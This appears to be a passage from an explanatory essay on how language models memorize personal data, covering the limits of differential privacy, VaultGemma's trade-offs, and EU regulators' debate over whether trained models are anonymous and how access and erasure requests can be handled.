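Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits each record's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients in a batch and adds random noise. In Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of about 0.61 C. A single record can add at most C, which is hard to distinguish from the noise, while a pattern shared by 10,000 records can add up to 10,000 C.

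The definition leads directly to a limit on counterfactual memorization. Let M be a measure of performance between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. The set of models with M above some threshold t is one possible S, so the inequality holds for every t. Averaging over all thresholds gives

E[M | IN] = ∫₀¹ Pr(M > t | IN) dt ≤ e^ε × E[M | OUT] + δ

This is a weak limit on accuracy over a whole document. The chess club's page had an OUT accuracy of 0.40 in the earlier example. With ε = 2, e^ε is 7.39, so the formula allows an IN accuracy of up to 2.96, which is no restriction because accuracy cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition to the error rate 1 − M, with IN and OUT exchanged, gives a slightly tighter limit. The IN error must be at least 0.60/7.39 = 0.08, so IN accuracy can reach 0.92 and the counterfactual score 0.52, compared with the page's actual score of 0.25.

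For a secret that is hard to guess, the same formula is very strict. Let M be the probability that the model gives to a random ten-digit number, which is 10⁻¹⁰ on average in OUT models. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the average probability in IN models is at most

7.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one in 1.2 billion. Without DP it could be close to one.

This works only because δ is so small. The DP runs in the TRAP study of essays used δ = 10⁻⁵, which would permit a probability 100,000 times that of the OUT models. A procedure that published the secret in one run in 100,000 would meet that standard.

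### Copies under differential privacy

If k records contain the secret, the definition covers their removal only one at a time. Applying it k times multiplies the factors:

E[M | IN] ≤ e^(kε) × E[M | OUT] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With VaultGemma's values, the limit for the ten-digit number weakens quickly.

| Records with the secret | Highest average probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
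| 2 | 1 in 160 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 12 | No limit |

Seven copies is realistic, since VaultGemma's training mixture contained some documents up to seven times. Its guarantee applies to each copy as a separate record, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens that may hold part of a document or several documents. Extra passes over the same record do not count as copies, because the guarantee covers the whole training run. DP therefore protects a fact stated once much better than a repeated one, whether the fact consists of rare tokens or common ones.

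Deduplication helps by reducing k, but only for repeated wording. If five websites give Mara Ellwood's address in five different ways, k remains five. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, combined deduplication with a filter that masks private text, and used DP only on sentences that might still contain secrets. If the filter misses a share γ of secrets, the protection for a randomly chosen secret improves from ε to

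ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 2 and a filter that misses one secret in ten, ε′ is 0.49. This value describes the risk before anyone knows which secrets the filter will miss. A secret it misses has only the original protection of ε = 2. On two sets of customer dialogues, models trained with the method predicted text almost as well as models trained without it.

### What differential privacy costs

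Google Research's announcement of *VaultGemma* lists the drawbacks of differentially private training as less stable training, much larger batches and more computation. Each VaultGemma update used about 518,000 sequences, compared with 1,024 for Pythia. The benefit was that VaultGemma showed no exact or near-exact recitation when Google prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50.

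VaultGemma is much less capable than the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, with the widest gap in factual knowledge. It answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. On easy science questions, the figures were 51.8% and 71.3%. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so DP may not explain the whole gap, but Feldman's theorem would lead one to expect large losses on rarely stated facts.

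Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still used VaultGemma as their example of DP pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the Wikipedia article on the topic. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The figure for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that had never trained on those articles, was 39.1%. The models trained with DP made false statements about what they had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving it out.

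To find out how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it, the same researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without DP, the model recalled facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and with ε of 13 or less it learned none, even after 900 appearances in total. These thresholds come from a small model and five facts at each frequency, so they probably don't apply to training with batches as large as VaultGemma's. But they show a basic problem with DP, which suppresses a rare public fact in the same way as a private phone number.

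DP looks better on some tests of prediction. *LLM-CEG* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on 300 sentences from patient records. Its perplexity on general text was about 120 with DP and 180 without, because the noise kept it from overfitting. However, Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning with DP often gave lower perplexity but less factually accurate articles than ordinary fine-tuning on the same topics.

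For many organisations, using DP only in fine-tuning is the more practical choice. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented Google's tools for doing this with Gemma models. Private fine-tuning protects the clinic's records but not the text from pretraining. If the original model had already memorised Mara Ellwood's address from the chess club's page, private fine-tuning would not guarantee its removal.

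## Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model has stored Mara Ellwood's address, the law may treat the model as containing her personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it does not apply to anonymous information. A company could therefore run an anonymous model without having any obligations to her under the GDPR for that use, even if it had unlawfully collected her address for training. If the model is not anonymous, she may be able to demand that the company disclose and erase what the model holds about her.

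### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. National authorities disagreed on this. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that such models are not always anonymous, so authorities must judge each one separately.

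A model designed to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice, is never anonymous. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training data is insignificant, both by direct extraction from the model and through queries. Direct extraction includes probabilistic extraction and inferring the data from the model with little or no prompting. Queries count whether or not the person making them meant to obtain personal data. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used.

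The test covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider the cost and time an attack takes, present and foreseeable technology, other information the attacker may have, and who can access the model. A model's parameters might count as anonymous inside one company but not after publication, when unknown people can attack them with unknown methods.

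A footnote adds the uniqueness of training records to these factors, which makes rarity part of the legal test. The EDPB does not explain how uniqueness should count. In the experiments, a unique record can have a high counterfactual score, but models reproduce repeated records far more readily. A developer who checked only unique records could therefore miss the people whose data is most exposed to extraction.

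### What a developer must show

The developer has to supply the evidence. It should document how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, how it trained the model and how it limits the output. Authorities should also look at audits and at tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the recitation of training data. No single item is conclusive, and passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

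Some items on the EDPB's list deserve less weight than others. The list includes methods that reduce overfitting, but dropout and weight decay hardly protected the planted secrets in the canary experiments. It also includes the ratio of training data to parameters, which can limit how much a model stores per token on average, but a model may still store one record almost completely. The EDPB singles out differential privacy as an example of a crucial measure. Differential privacy fits the phrase "any data subject" better because its guarantee covers every record, though that guarantee weakens when several records contain the same secret.

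### The Hamburg position

Five months before the opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI) had concluded that language models store no personal data. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) argues that a tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that the model learns only how such tokens tend to follow one another. An internet address or a vehicle identification number points to a particular device or car, and so to a person. According to the HmbBfDI, a token like "ller" does not point to a person, and neither do the numbers that relate it to other tokens.

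The authority also argued that output can match training data by coincidence, and that deliberate attacks don't settle whether a model contains personal data. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, only lawful means that take proportionate effort count. Attacks on models need expertise and time, checking the results requires the training data, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

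If a trained model contains no personal data, then storing it is not processing personal data. People could demand access or erasure only for the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model, and a company that uses another firm's model would not be responsible for unlawful training.

The argument from tokens would also imply that a compressed file contains no names, even though it contains the information needed to restore them. Coincidence can't explain how code models reproduced long random keys. The argument about effort is stronger, because a stranger who gets an address from a commercial chatbot often can't tell whether it is right. But someone with an open model can rank the 2,000 addresses in Eastmere without having the training data or bypassing any safeguard.

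Both authorities consider only reasonable means, so they disagree partly about how hard extraction is. They also disagree about the law. The HmbBfDI considered the available means irrelevant to what a model stores because, in its view, the fragments and the links between them don't relate to anyone. The EDPB holds that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

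Other authorities were divided too. The HmbBfDI cited Danish guidance from 2023 that compares a model to a statistical report. In October 2024, the authority in Baden-Württemberg, another German state, took the view that numerically coded data can identify a person. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, providers must therefore assess whether outsiders could obtain personal data as output.

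### Changes up to late 2026

Hamburg has apparently given up its position. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) cites two independent, unnamed sources who said that the authority explicitly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The court ruled in May 2025, and Pesch criticizes it for relying on unsupported assertions when it weighed Meta's interests against those of the people affected.

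The authority's later practice is consistent with that account. In October 2025 the HmbBfDI finished reviewing LLMoin, a chatbot for the city's administration, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. Using Opinion 28/2024 as its standard, it examined whether filters and standing instructions sufficiently limited the extraction of personal data from the language model. It found them adequate because only a limited group of staff would use the system. This is weak evidence that the authority changed its mind, since it had recommended such safeguards in 2024 while doubting that the law required them.

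Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, opened a consultation in July 2025 with a warning that models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in substance (BfDI, 2025). *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) presented the results from 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. One sixth of respondents considered language models always anonymous, one sixth considered them never anonymous, and two thirds wanted a judgement based on the risk in each case. 37% called the risk of extraction real or high, and 27% called it low. Some of those who saw little risk argued that models reveal data only about public figures. That may often be true of recitation, which depends on repetition, but the Enron experiments recovered private people's card and social security numbers.

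The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital rules, put the definition of personal data under review (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition and add standards for pseudonymization, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They also want to make AI training easier, and the campaign group noyb objects that their position opens "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. If its position prevails, the definition behind Opinion 28/2024 will stay the same.

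### The legal test and the three measures

A low average extraction rate can't satisfy a test that protects every data subject, because the average can be low even when a few people's data is fully exposed.

Random testing can't rule out a small group of people whose data can be extracted. If a developer attacks the records of 3,000 randomly chosen people and extracts nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 people are exposed, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With ten million people in the training data, almost 10,000 could still be exposed. It is therefore almost impossible to prove by testing alone that a model meets the EDPB's standard, if the standard is read literally. Developers could get closer by testing the people most likely to be exposed, such as those whose details recur in the data, and by planting invented records of each kind in the training data.

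A language model can also reveal details from texts that made up very little of its training data. In Hubble, the larger model could supply details from the repeated biographies, even though the planted texts were a tiny share of the training data. The HmbBfDI's annual report also covers a police system that detects suspicious movements on video. Its developer argued that nobody could realistically reconstruct Hamburg's footage from the model, partly because the footage made up very little of the training data. Whether or not that reasoning holds for the video system, it fails for language models.

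Regulators disagree about whether membership inference can help show that a model contains personal data. The HmbBfDI wrote in 2024 that these attacks can show which data a developer probably used, but not whether the model stores them. The EDPB still expects developers to test for membership inference, which makes sense when the fact that someone's data was used is itself sensitive, as with a clinic's patients. But current attacks are too unreliable to settle one person's complaint about a large pretrained model.

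Counterfactual memorization comes closest to the idea of data "absorbed" in the parameters, but the legal test concerns what someone can obtain from the model. A high score for the chess club's page shows that the page changed the model, but not that anyone can retrieve the address. That score is still a reason to look more closely at the private details on the page.

A low counterfactual memorization score doesn't establish anonymity. If several websites give Mara Ellwood's address, each page can score near zero, because models trained without that page can still learn the address from the others. The law protects people rather than individual pages, so the more relevant comparison would be with models trained on none of the pages about her. Training such models for every person in a web-scale data set would be too expensive.

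### Requests for access and erasure

Suppose Mara Ellwood asks a developer what its model has stored about her. The developer can search the training data for information about her, but this doesn't show what the model has stored. Asking the model where she lives is also a poor test, because a confident answer may be made up, and the model may answer wrongly even if it has stored her address.

A better method would be to compare the probability the model assigns to her real address with the probabilities it assigns to similar invented ones. The developer would need to know the address, which it could take from its training data or from her. A clear gap would be good evidence that the model had stored something about the address, but a small gap would be hard to interpret when only one person is tested. In the federal consultation, 16% of respondents said it was impossible to determine whether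 a model contained a given person's data.

Bortnikov and Gosten summarize three options for erasure that came out of the consultation. Deleting the data and retraining the model is the most reliable but costs the most. Unlearning changes the finished model, but only 4% of respondents considered it usable. Most respondents (76%) preferred to act on the system around the model, for example by filtering its output. Hamburg's chatbot takes this approach, using a denylist to block output about people who have objected or asked for erasure.

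A filter can protect Mara Ellwood from the chatbot's users, but it leaves the parameters unchanged. The model would still assign her address the same probability after her name, and anyone with a copy of the model could still rank it against other addresses. Filters therefore offer reasonable protection if the model stays on its operator's servers, but very little if anyone can download it.

Whether erasure appears to have worked depends on the measure used. As with unlearning, failing to extract a person's address from a model is weak evidence that it was erased. Comparing the model with models that never trained on the address is a better test. The counterfactual measure can also show which deletions would help. If five pages contain the address, deleting one and retraining may have almost no effect, so the person's erasure request should cover all five.

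Pesch adds that a model may still reveal training data that a website or search engine has removed at someone's request, which undermines the right to be forgotten. Removing one person's data from a model can also make the remaining data easier to extract. Pesch therefore accepts that a filter may sometimes serve people's interests adequately.

The EDPB suggests, as one of several voluntary safeguards, that developers let people report memorized data and explain how to reproduce it, so that the developer can try to make the model unlearn it. This would help someone whose details a chatbot recites, but not someone whose rare record it hardly ever outputs.

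If training was unlawful, authorities have stronger powers and can order a developer to erase part of the data set or, where that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole data set or the model itself. They may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead. Deleting the model would be the surest way to remove Mara Ellwood's data, but an authority is very unlikely to order this for a large general model because of one private address.

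### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

All these tests examine one model or one system. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Disclosure* that people can suffer harm even if every part would pass its own review. They call a privacy harm compositional if each step is lawful by itself, the harm requires every step, and the chain as a whole moves information out of the setting in which the person shared it, with a real effect on that person.

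In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the past illness. The survivor tells a chatbot about fears that the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature saves this. Later the chatbot helps fill in an insurance form. Its draft doesn't mention cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. The legal protection has failed even though no company passed on a medical record.

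The example concerns saved conversations, not information in a model's parameters. A careful review of the chatbot might catch the problem at the second step by testing the chatbot on insurance forms. KC and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this step may already violate the GDPR's limits on using data for new purposes. They reply that the chatbot's declared purpose, personal assistance, would cover the step.

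Outputs that are harmless separately can also reveal personal data when combined. Suppose a model has stored 4.5 bits about Mara Ellwood's address, the amount that Tan and colleagues measured for an identifier that appeared once. That narrows 2,000 addresses down to about 90, which reveals little. Suppose another system mentions that she lives beside the canal, as one household in 100 does. If the two clues are independent, together they leave about one address. Opinion 28/2024 partly covers this case, because authorities must consider what other information an attacker may have. But a developer that tests only whether its own model outputs complete addresses would miss this risk.
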